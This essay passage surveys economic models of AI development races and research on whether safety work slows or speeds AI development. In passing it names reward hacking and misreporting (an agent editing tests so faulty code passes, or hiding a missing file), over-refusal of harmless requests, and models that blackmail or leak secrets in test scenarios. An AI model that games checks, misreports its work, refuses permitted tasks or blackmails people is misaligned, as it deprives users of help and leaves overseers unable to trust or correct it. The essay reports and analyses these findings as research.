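The trade-off is starker in *To regulate or not* (2019), by Han, Pereira and colleagues. In each round of the race, a developer can play safe, which costs a little and moves it forward at speed 1, or play unsafe, which costs nothing and moves it forward at a higher speed u. A developer who always plays unsafe finishes in W/u rounds, rather than the W rounds needed at the safe speed, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything.

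Developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. In a short race the final prize, B, is worth far more than any income along the way. Two safe developers share it and earn B/2W per round each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner but risk a setback, so they earn (1 − p)uB/2W. Both are better off playing safe if

p > 1 − 1/u

But a safe developer who meets an unsafe one gets none of the prize. Against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, playing safe pays better only if

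p > 1 − 1/(3u)

With u at 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the developers would be better off if they acted safely but they end up acting unsafely.

If unsafe development is only 1% faster, the dilemma zone runs from about 0.01 to 0.67, wider than before. The faster developer wins the whole prize even if it finishes just ahead. If unsafe development is 1% slower, safe developers win the whole prize and the zone vanishes. So in a short race, whether safety slows developers down at all matters far more than how much it slows them.

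Han and colleagues consider only values of u above 1. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues put the same game on networks where some developers have many more rivals than others, and found that this made unsafe development less common. They tried only unsafe speeds from 1 to 5.

Recent experiments have kept the same rule. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which compares language models with people, a safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. Over an average race of nine rounds, a company that always plays safe moves forward by 9 and one that never does moves forward by 13.5. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players tended to copy their opponent's last move. These findings are useful for understanding how players respond to a trade-off,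 but they don't show whether players would look for a way around it, because the rules don't contain one.

### One budget for safety and speed

In other models safety has no direct effect on speed, but the two compete for the same resources. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, have each developer buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety:

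performance = B × (compute for performance)^β

safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

A developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. A developer's safety is the odds that it does not cause a disaster, so a safety of 3 means a 75% chance of not causing one. A, B, α and β describe how productive the compute is.

The number θ describes how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. Jensen and colleagues call it the "safety elasticity of performance". An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety for the same safety compute. If θ is 0, performance makes no difference to safety. If θ is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

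In the equations, performance affects safety but safety doesn't affect performance, though the name could suggest otherwise. Suppose A and B are 1, α and β are 0.5, and a developer has 100 units of compute. If it uses all of them for performance, its performance is 10. If it moves 36 units to safety, performance falls to 8. The chance of avoiding a disaster is then 43% with θ at 1, 86% with θ at 0, and 94% with θ at −0.5. The developer loses a fifth of its performance in every case, and θ changes only how much safety the 36 units produce.

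Jensen and colleagues say that the cost of safety may be small or nonexistent when θ is low or negative. Their example is self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. That sounds like a case in which safety makes a product more competitive, an effect the equations don't include.

The value of θ still matters a good deal for policy. When a developer doubles its compute for both purposes, its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, safety rises by 19% if θ is 0.5 and falls by 29% if θ is 2. More expensive compute therefore makes the race safer only if θ is greater than α/β. Subsidising the weaker developer works better when θ is low, and subsidising the stronger one works better when θ is high.

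*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also models firms as dividing scarce resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, would match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work.) Putting more resources into safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When more firms share the same pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, so both total speed and the risk increase. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk, depending on the number of firms.

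According to an account from the authors' university, UChicago Harris (2026), extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because firms can then pursue both safety and speed. The same account explains that a firm might keep racing even if it expects AGI to do more harm than good, because a rival's disaster would hurt it anyway, so it may as well try to win. Such a firm would presumably welcome safety work that made it faster, but the model doesn't include any.

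### Customers as a third claim on compute

A developer can also pay for safety without slowing its research, if it takes the compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, includes this third use of compute:

customers' share + research share + safety share = 1

Gan models a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Only research compute drives progress, and it has diminishing returns, so halving it at any given moment cuts speed by 29%. Safety compute builds up knowledge that reduces the danger of all later systems. At full speed, labs put 50% of their compute into research and 5% into safety, and the takeoff takes 18 months. Halving the research share would stretch the takeoff to 22.1 months. The delay is fairly short because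 total compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches each level of capability.

When the labs race in this model, they choose only their research share. Safety stays at 5% and customers get the rest. Racing is dangerous because safety knowledge has less time to build up. With three racing labs, the takeoff lasts 18 months and ends in catastrophe 75% of the time. A shared rule on research would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to about 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so these results are best taken as illustrations.

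In Gan's model, safety affects speed indirectly, by changing how much labs want to hurry. When one check makes safety research twice as productive as in the main case, racing labs raise their research share from 50% to 95%, the most the model allows, because a month of delay then prevents less danger. The risk still falls, to 44%. But labs also go to 95% when safety research is a quarter less productive than in the main case, because they then learn too little from waiting to make it worthwhile.

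### Waiting for safety to catch up

In some models, safety improves at its own pace and developers decide whether to wait for it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or public institutions, rises at a fixed rate g below 1. If the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. Neither firm can spend anything on safety.

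Suppose the firms are level and their profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced. If g is 0.5 and they stay at the threshold, profits grow by 5% a year with no risk of disaster. Racing is then better for the pair only if its yearly risk of disaster is below 5%.

Each firm's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but pacing (holding back for safety) is not. At intermediate levels of risk both are equilibria, and when the risk is high only pacing is. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance.

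Faster safety progress can raise development speed in this model. Two firms that keep to the threshold move at speed g, the rate of safety progress, so if g rose from 0.4 to 0.6, they would develop AI 50% faster. But no firm can raise g, because it is a fixed input to the model.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also treats safety as something developers learn by waiting, but it sketches an extension in which they can invest to learn faster. After t years of waiting, safety reaches 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate of learning. If λ is 0.1, safety takes 23 years to reach 90%, and doubling λ would cut that to 11.5 years.

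A developer would therefore save a lot of time by investing in safety if it refused to launch below 90%, or wasn't allowed to, but would save none if it was willing to launch at any level. This saving depends on somebody enforcing a standard, unlike the savings from less rework, which a firm gets even if nobody else cares about its defects.

### Safety that customers pay for

A safer product can also earn more money. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives somebody bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Each agency's cost per unit sold is

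cost = a + b/(safety data)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b sets how much accidents add. With a at 0.3, b at 0.4 and β at 0.5 (invented values), the cost is 0.7 with one unit of safety data, 0.5 with four and 0.4 with sixteen.

A safer model is worth more to the agencies, so the supplier can charge them more for access. But Tsoy finds that suppliers may invest too little in safety because they don't get the whole benefit. If safety work saved an agency $10 and the two sides split the gain equally, the supplier would get $5, so it would turn down work that cost between $5 and $10, even though that work was worth doing. Competition generally has the opposite effect on the agencies, leading them to invest more than would be best for their industry's total profit.

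Tsoy's model is almost the reverse of the race models, because in it safety helps a firm compete and does not make its product less useful. But the model does not include a race or development time. It covers only everyday errors and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. An agency will pay to avoid embarrassing chatbots, but it has much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

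### Safety research that also advances capability

The nearest thing to a race model in which safety work raises speed is a variant in another paper by Gan, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). It uses the same three-way split of compute, but a regulator decides how a single lab divides it. In most of the paper, safety work has no effect on capability. In the variant, each unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of research compute does. The research share in the equation for progress becomes

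research share + 0.2 × safety share

Suppose the lab raises its safety share from 5% to 15%. The takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed, and Gan's formula for its length gives the following results.

| Source of the extra safety compute | Takeoff if safety work does not advance capability | Takeoff if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 18.0 months | 17.8 months |
| Research | 19.3 months | 19.0 months |

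Safety work speeds up development slightly if its compute comes from serving customers, but still slows development if the compute comes from research. Moving a unit of compute from research to safety loses one unit of progress and regains only a fifth of one. Under a formula like this, when the total budget for research and safety is fixed, safety work could speed up a lab only if a unit of safety compute advanced capability more than a unit of research compute did, and such work would not normally be called safety research.

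Even this small effect matters to the regulator. Gan compares 13 possible technologies and asks how much harm it does to commit to a rule before knowing which one is real. In one of the main cases, the worst error adds 5.9 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Knowing in advance whether safety work advances capability would eliminate that error, while knowing whether safety research was unproductive would not reduce it. If safety work speeds up development, a given amount of it causes less delay and less loss to customers, so the regulator can require more of it.

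### A speed function with a peak

Careful practice seems to have saved time for some carmakers and software teams by making their other work more productive. None of these models includes a similar effect of safety practice on a developer's other work. The following function, invented for illustration, includes one.

Let s be the share of a developer's effort that goes into safety. The remaining 1 − s goes into capability. Each hour of capability work becomes 1 + bs times as productive, perhaps because researchers waste fewer training runs on faults that somebody could have caught earlier. The developer's speed is then

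v(s) = (1 − s)(1 + bs)

| Share of effort on safety | Speed if b = 0 | Speed if b = 1 | Speed if b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 1.12 |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.68 |

When b is 0, safety only uses up effort, as in a model with one fixed budget. When b is 3, speed rises by a third as the developer moves the first third of its effort into safety. Speed then falls, returning to its original level when safety takes two-thirds of the effort.

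In general, speed peaks when s is (b − 1)/2b, provided that b is greater than 1. If b is 1 or less, any safety work slows the developer down. Requiring b to be greater than 1 is quite demanding, because when a lab moves the first 1% of its effort into safety, the other 99% has to become slightly more than 1% more productive for the lab to speed up. However large b is, the fastest developer never spends more than half its effort on safety.

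In this very simple function, the benefit of safety work rises in a straight line. In practice, the first checks probably help more than later ones, but any function that rises at first and eventually falls would lead to similar conclusions.

### What racers would choose

When b is 3, a racer who cares only about speed still spends a third of its effort on safety. Competition can therefore push safety's share of effort down to a third, but not to zero as it can in a model with a plain trade-off between safety and speed.

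A developer that values safety as well as speed will choose a safety share above one third, where speed peaks. If its payoff is its speed plus 0.6 times its safety share, it chooses a share of 0.43 and moves at a speed of 1.30. It goes past the peak because the curve is nearly flat there. Raising the share from a third to 0.35 lowers speed by less than 0.1%, while a step of the same size from 0.6 lowers it by about 2.5%. So although raising the share to a third did not reduce speed, the developer now faces a trade-off between speed and further safety. In the terms used for carmakers, it has reached its performance frontier.

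If society puts a weight of 1.6 on safety instead of 0.6, the best share is 0.6, with a speed of 1.12, which is still faster than a developer with no safety practice. Two rivals that cared about safety exactly as much as society does would also choose 0.6 if there were no prize for winning. Now suppose there is a prize, and each rival's chance of winning it is its fraction of their combined speed. Both choose a share of 0.48 if the prize is worth 4, on the same scale as speed, and 0.39 if it is worth 20. Because they speed up equally, neither gains an advantage, and one of them would have won the prize anyway.

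The dilemma described by Han and colleagues disappears if safe developers devote 60% of their work to safety and unsafe developers devote none, because the safe developers are then faster. It can return if unsafe developers devote a third of their work to safety, the share that makes them fastest. They are then 19% faster than safe developers, and by Han and colleagues' formulas for a short race, there is a dilemma whenever the chance of a setback is between 0.16 and 0.72. Rivals are then tempted to limit safety work to a third of the total rather than abandon it.

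The policy needed depends on where developers start. If they are below a third, showing them that they could go faster may be enough, because they would then want to change. Getting them from a third to 0.6 takes a rule, an agreement or something else that changes what they gain by winning.

A more serious problem is that treating safety as one quantity hides which kind of safety work a developer does. Some safety work, such as testing for faults in training code, could easily save a developer time, while other work, such as preventing criminals from misusing a finished model, might save it none. A developer that cared only about speed would put its whole third into the first kind. An outsider who looked only at the total would see the developer putting a lot into safety, and could easily feel more reassured than they should.

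### Less time for everyone else

Safety practice that makes every developer faster also makes dangerous capabilities arrive sooner. Suppose such a capability is ten years away at a speed of 1, and b is again 3.

| Share of effort on safety | Years until the capability arrives | Safety work by then, in years of the developer's full effort |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 8.9 | 5.4 |

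If a developer devotes a third of its work to safety instead of none, it gains 2.5 years' worth of safety work, but everyone else has 2.5 fewer years to prepare. Governments have less time to pass laws, and outside researchers have less time to study each generation of models. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how useful the developer's safety work is compared with what everyone else would have done with the time.

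Going from a third to 0.6 has no such drawback, since it adds both safety work and time. So racers would willingly adopt the part of safety that has mixed effects on everyone else and resist the part that is more clearly beneficial.

In the variant from Gan's allocation paper, safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe slightly less if it also advances capability, because dangerous systems arrive sooner. Under one rule, with 50% of compute in research and 14.5% in safety, the risk is 58.05% if safety work does not advance capability and 58.68% if it does. Both are well below the 75% risk at full speed.

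Slower development can also increase risk. In Gan's race model, a lab that develops slowly spends more months at each level of capability, and each month carries some danger. If nobody learned anything about safety in the meantime, going slowly would only prolong the exposure. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) discuss a similar argument for going faster: safety researchers need advanced systems to study and to help with the work. But they conclude that racing would make safety research less effective and leave society less time to adapt.

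### Would racers find the peak?

Most race models assume a plain trade-off between safety and speed. This would be right if developers had already adopted every safety practice that saves them time, since any further safety would then slow them down. But developers would have to be good at finding the level of safety at which they work fastest. Western carmakers were not good at finding the equivalent level of quality, since they still lagged far behind on engineering hours a decade after the first Harvard results. Repenning and Sterman's capability trap suggests that pressure, which is high in a race, makes such gains easier to miss.

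The delay before a new practice makes work faster may be the main obstacle. Suppose b is 3 and a developer goes from doing no safety work to spending a third of its effort on it, the share that gives the highest speed, but its other work becomes more productive only after six months. For those six months its speed is 0.67, because it has moved a third of its effort to safety. After that its speed is 1.33. It doesn't make up the lost progress until the end of month 12.

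The developer ends up about 11% ahead of a rival who changed nothing if the race lasts 18 months, but 11% behind if it lasts 9 months. In the 9-month race, a developer who cared only about winning would be right not to make the change. Forecasts that Gan cites put the median length of the takeoff between 9 and 18 months.

AI developers might learn faster than carmakers did. A lab that trains many models a year can compare methods far more often than a firm that launches a few cars, and it may not have to wait six months to see a benefit. But a lab, like a software firm, could easily count the time that care takes, miss the rework it prevents, and conclude that b is zero.

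## Does safety work speed up AI development in practice?

The speed function depends on how much safety work helps with everything else a developer does, and nobody seems to have measured that directly. Measuring it would require comparing how long similar AI projects took with more and less safety work. Most of the evidence is instead about whether safety training makes a model more useful. Neither faster development nor a more useful model is the same as a lower risk of catastrophe. For example, training a chatbot to stop inventing facts makes it more useful, but may add months to development and leave it just as likely to help somebody make a weapon.

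### Training on human feedback

The best-known example of safety work improving a product is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had been trained to predict the next word on a web page, not to do what a user asks. When somebody asked it in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote three more requests for stories.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tried to fix this in three steps. They first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts, many of them written by contractors. The contractors then ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model towards answers that the second model scored highly.

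Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 85% of the time. When GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task, they still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

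Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one of these is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations a second). The feedback training took 60, or 1.6% as much. So for these customers' tasks, feedback improved the model more than making it 100 times larger did, and used far less computing. This suggests a big saving in development time, but Ouyang and colleagues compared computing, not months of work, and hiring 40 contractors and collecting their rankings also takes time.

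The training made the model worse at some things, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers call this loss an "alignment tax", and they worried that developers would not adopt a method with a high tax. When they mixed some of GPT-3's original training data into the last step, the losses shrank on every benchmark. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on one benchmark, a test of common sense, but still scored lower on translation and two reading tests.

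InstructGPT is much weaker evidence about serious harm. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when told to be toxic it was much worse, because it had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) considers a catastrophic version of this problem, in which a more obedient system is more dangerous in the hands of a malicious user. The paper treats whether alignment work raises that risk as an open empirical question, and suggests that robustness research may help limit it.

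### Models that please the grader

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to score well without doing what its developer wanted. A coding agent might edit a test so that faulty code passes, or report a job as finished without mentioning that a required file was missing. Like hidden defects in a car project, these faults will probably waste more time the later somebody finds them.

Suppose an agent hits ten obstacles a week and reports five of them. A reported obstacle takes half an hour to sort out and an unreported one takes six hours, so the obstacles take 32.5 hours a week. If safety training gets the agent to report nine of the ten, the total falls to 10.5 hours. These numbers are invented. We can infer that real teams would also save time, but we can't yet say how much.

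A model can learn to satisfy its grader even during safety training. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes out its working before it answers. They used a standard method in which the grader gives a single score for whether the response is safe. On a test with harmful requests, safe answers rose from 85% to 98%, but a score for how safely the model reasoned fell from 38 to 12. The model seems to have learned to refuse without working out what was wrong with the request. A developer who checked only the answers would have thought the training had gone well.

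With another standard method, the reasoning score barely changed. Sun and colleagues then used separate scores for the model's reasoning about safety, the absence of malicious content, the agreement between reasoning and answer, and the usefulness of the answer. The share of safe answers rose to nearly 100%, and the reasoning score rose to 76. Their method differs from the standard ones in several other ways, so the separate scores may not explain all of the improvement. Sun and colleagues also didn't measure whether the improvement saved time later.

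### Cheaper proofs

Developers could also save time if safety checks took less work. The most thorough check is a mathematical proof that a program is free of some kind of fault, but such proofs used to be rare. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005, among the first major successes. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verification took years of expert effort and was impractical for most real software.

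Anthropic and a company called Theorem had the AI model Claude write proofs that code in 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs use) won't crash. Volunteers and companies already test these libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 of the places where these tests feed in data. Each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes, while fuzzing tries only some of them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and it had to fix some of them before it could finish the proof.

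Anthropic compares this with seL4, the core of an operating system, which took experts 20 person-years to verify. The comparison is loose, because the seL4 proof shows that the system does what its specification requires, which is much harder to prove than that a program won't crash. The saving in expert labour must still be large, but it is inferred from older projects, not measured by doing the same proofs both ways.

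In the 100-fault project, the four-week checks saved time only if a late fix took more than 0.185 week. If the checks took one week, that threshold would fall to 0.13 week. With late fixes at 0.15 week, the checks would then shorten the project by 1.1 weeks instead of lengthening it by 1.9. Faster checks can therefore improve both speed and quality where slower checks would improve quality but delay the project, even if the faults are just as harmful.

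These proofs cover ordinary software and assume a simplified model of the computer it runs on. An AI developer could use similar proofs for its training code, or for the barriers that keep a model off the internet during testing. But nobody knows how to write "will not deceive its users" as a property that a proof checker could verify, so the saving doesn't yet extend to the behaviour of the AI itself.

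### The safety tax on reasoning models

The clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, making five passes through the set. Each refusal followed a short, fixed line of thought in one version of the data and a long chain of reasoning in the other. The researchers then gave the models three tests of mathematics and science, and 1,000 new harmful questions.

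| Stage of training | Average accuracy on the three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After safety training with short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After safety training with reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered accuracy by 31 percentage points and left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Training on refusals that included reasoning lowered accuracy by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The earlier reasoning training had also made the model less safe, more than tripling the share of harmful answers.

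The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so it added little time to the project. The measured downside was a less useful model. This would delay a developer only if they tried to restore the lost ability.

Some of the figures are rough. One of the three tests has only 30 questions, so a drop from 40% to 13% means the model solved four problems instead of 12. Huang and colleagues also describe their procedure as a simplified version of how companies train such models. A developer would expect a model trained only on refusals to forget some mathematics.

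The tax also varied a lot between models. With reasoned refusals, one model lost one point on the science test, while its harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. Another lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers. Its developer would have given up performance without gaining any safety, like the invented carmaker that took 60 months to build a car it could have built in 48. This suggests the method was poor, and that a better one might have avoided much of the loss.

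### Shrinking the loss

Huang and colleagues suspected that safety training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would have written itself. The model that lost only one point had learned from refusals written by a closely related model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests this idea by rewriting the examples to suit the model being trained. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with the short refusals and by 21.2% with another set. The more the examples differed from the model's own writing, the more reasoning ability it lost. These improvements are relative to models that ordinary safety training had already damaged, so they do not show that the damage disappeared.

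Sun and colleagues went further. They trained on safety and reasoning problems together, and corrected each step of training when the two goals conflicted. A training step is a small change to all the model's parameters, so one can treat it as an arrow with a direction and a length. If s is the step that would most improve safety and r is the step that would most improve reasoning, the corrected safety step is

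s − [min(0, s·r) ÷ |r|²] × r

Here s·r is negative when the two steps partly oppose each other, and |r| is the length of r. In a model with two parameters, for example, r might be (1, 0) and s might be (−1, 2). The safety step would undo some of the improvement in reasoning because its first number is negative. The formula changes it to (0, 2), which removes the part that harms reasoning and keeps the rest. If the two steps don't conflict, the formula leaves s unchanged. The guarantee is exact only for very small steps, and larger ones can still do some harm.

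| Parameters | General ability before | General ability after | Safety before | Safety after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.9 | 47.4 | 31.0 | 82.7 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 64.8 | 44.0 | 92.8 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | 73.8 | 65.8 | 94.3 |

The safety tax has almost disappeared on average, although the middle model fell six points on one of the two coding tests. The researchers also trained the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, while its score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6 to 85.3. This agrees fairly well with *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which notes that earlier remedies also reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

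This still takes computing power and other resources. The largest model needed 500 training steps on 1,024 chips, a stock of reasoning problems, and another AI model to grade the answers. In his market model, Tsoy assumes that more safety data never makes an AI system less useful, partly because developers can mix in data that preserves its abilities. These results make that assumption look reasonable for a developer willing to devote the necessary resources to the mixing.

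If safety training leaves a model's other abilities unchanged, the developer loses only the time and computing that the training took. To speed up development, the training would have to make the developer's other work go faster, and none of these studies tested whether it does.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also become less useful by refusing too much. Researchers test for this with harmless requests that look harmful, such as how to kill a computer process. The figures below are from Sun and colleagues, all for models based on R1.

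| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safety score on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain (the reasoned refusals that Huang and colleagues used) | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| STAR-1, another set of safety examples | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| SAVeR² without harmless examples | 47.7% | 99.0 |
| SAVeR² with harmless examples | 22.3% | 96.1 |

The new method made the model refuse almost half of these harmless requests. Adding harmless examples to the training cut refusals by more than half, but the model still refused nearly five times as many as it had before the new method, and its safety score fell by three points. The good reasoning scores for the 7-billion-parameter model seem to come from the version trained without the harmless examples, because the safety scores reported alongside them match that version. So the evidence that the tax has gone doesn't cover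 the version trained with those examples, which a company would be more likely to release.

The effect of these wrongful refusals depends on how often a user's harmless requests look harmful. At a refusal rate of 22.3% on such requests, a user for whom they make up one in 100 requests would be wrongly refused about two times in 1,000. If they make up half, as they might for a toxicologist, the model would refuse more than one request in ten. The refusal rate measures some of the lost usefulness, but not the time users lose by rephrasing a question or looking elsewhere.

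A badly chosen safety score can encourage this fault. In *R-Judge*, a benchmark for AI agents, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) calculated that a model that labelled every record unsafe would score 2π/(1 + π) on the benchmark's main measure, where π is the share of records that are unsafe. Since π is 0.527, the score is 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested.

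### Testing before release

Testing an AI model before release takes computing power as well as time. Anthropic, as Gan notes, describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", and demand for it has historically exceeded supply. Gan's model assumes that research gets 50% of all compute. Moving 5% of all compute from research to testing would reduce that share to 45%, which is a tenth less compute for research. Progress would slow by somewhat less than a tenth, because research compute has diminishing returns. Good public figures on how much time and compute developers use for testing are hard to find.

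Testing can delay a release without slowing development. If a lab finishes a model every 16 weeks and tests each one for four weeks, its customers get every model four weeks later than they otherwise would. But if the researchers work on the next model during testing, the lab still finishes one every 16 weeks. Testing slows this pace only if it takes chips or people away from the next model, or reveals a fault that the researchers have to stop and fix.

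Testing can also save time if it prevents a longer delay. Suppose a serious fault would force the lab to withdraw a model for 20 weeks, and four weeks of testing reduce the risk from 30% to 5%. The tests avoid five weeks of withdrawal on average, so they are worth running even for a lab that cares only about how long its models are on sale. If testing instead reduced the risk from 20% to 5%, it would take four weeks to avoid an average of three. A lab therefore needs a realistic estimate of how often releases go wrong to know whether testing would save time.

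### The export controls of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company said it had to switch off both models for all customers to comply. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day.

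Customers therefore lost access to the models for about 19 days. The order may also have slowed Anthropic's research, because some of its staff could no longer use the company's own models, but Xinhua does not report any measure of this.

Better safety practice might not have prevented the interruption. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls after reviewing national security concerns, and that Anthropic had worked with the government. The company's cooperation may therefore have shortened the delay. But *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained why it had imposed the controls. If officials were worried about what foreign users could do with such capable models, tighter control over access might have helped, while more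 testing might only have confirmed their fears.

Zafar also notes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) traces that dispute to the company's request for assurances that nobody would use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. If the label and the restrictions were connected, which nobody has shown, Anthropic's safety commitment would have helped cause the delay. This case is therefore poor evidence either for or against the view that careful developers avoid interruptions.

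### Does the work improve safety or capability?

If safety work makes a model more useful, we can fairly ask whether it was really safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models that do well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of abilities such as mathematics and common sense, and combined the results into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. Then they calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability score.

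*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the study, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. Two popular alignment tests, which measure how much people or AI graders like a model's answers, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.62 with capability. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore improve its alignment scores just by training a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

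This weakens InstructGPT as an example of complementarity. The contractors preferred helpful answers, so training on their preferences predictably made the model more helpful. If we count everything that makes people like a model as safety, safety work will improve the product almost by definition.

However, these correlations compare finished models, so they don't show how a particular piece of safety work affected a model's abilities. Larger models may do better on both safety and capability tests without either improvement causing the other. A benchmark that tracks capability can also measure something that matters for safety, since a model that makes fewer things up is safer in some uses, whatever the reason. And if developers could find training methods that made models safer whenever they became more capable, competition to build more capable models would also improve safety.

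Later work suggests the link with capability depends on the kind of safety. Wang and colleagues put models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail somebody or leak secrets. Among 21 models, those that scored higher on knowledge tests behaved somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but this shrank to −0.16 with about 40 models. After allowing for knowledge, they also found no clear link between three safety scores and how well models handled customer-service tasks. They could reliably have detected only a strong link with about 20 models, so safer agents might still be moderately better or worse at these tasks.

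Greater capability can itself make a model more dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that one may reasonably judge GPT-5 less safe than the much older GPT-2, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) asks how often work that reduces false statements also improves the abilities a model would need to deceive its developers. Nobody knows yet, but such work could make a model more useful while also making a catastrophe more likely.

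One response is to pay only for safety work that doesn't raise capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use the measure from Ren and colleagues to turn down projects that correlate too strongly with capability. This makes some sense, because developers already have reason to pay for work that improves their products. But the fund would also turn down any safety practice that made development faster, even if it prevented a lot of harm and developers had overlooked it, as Western carmakers for years overlooked ways to save time.

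### How far AI safety resembles product quality

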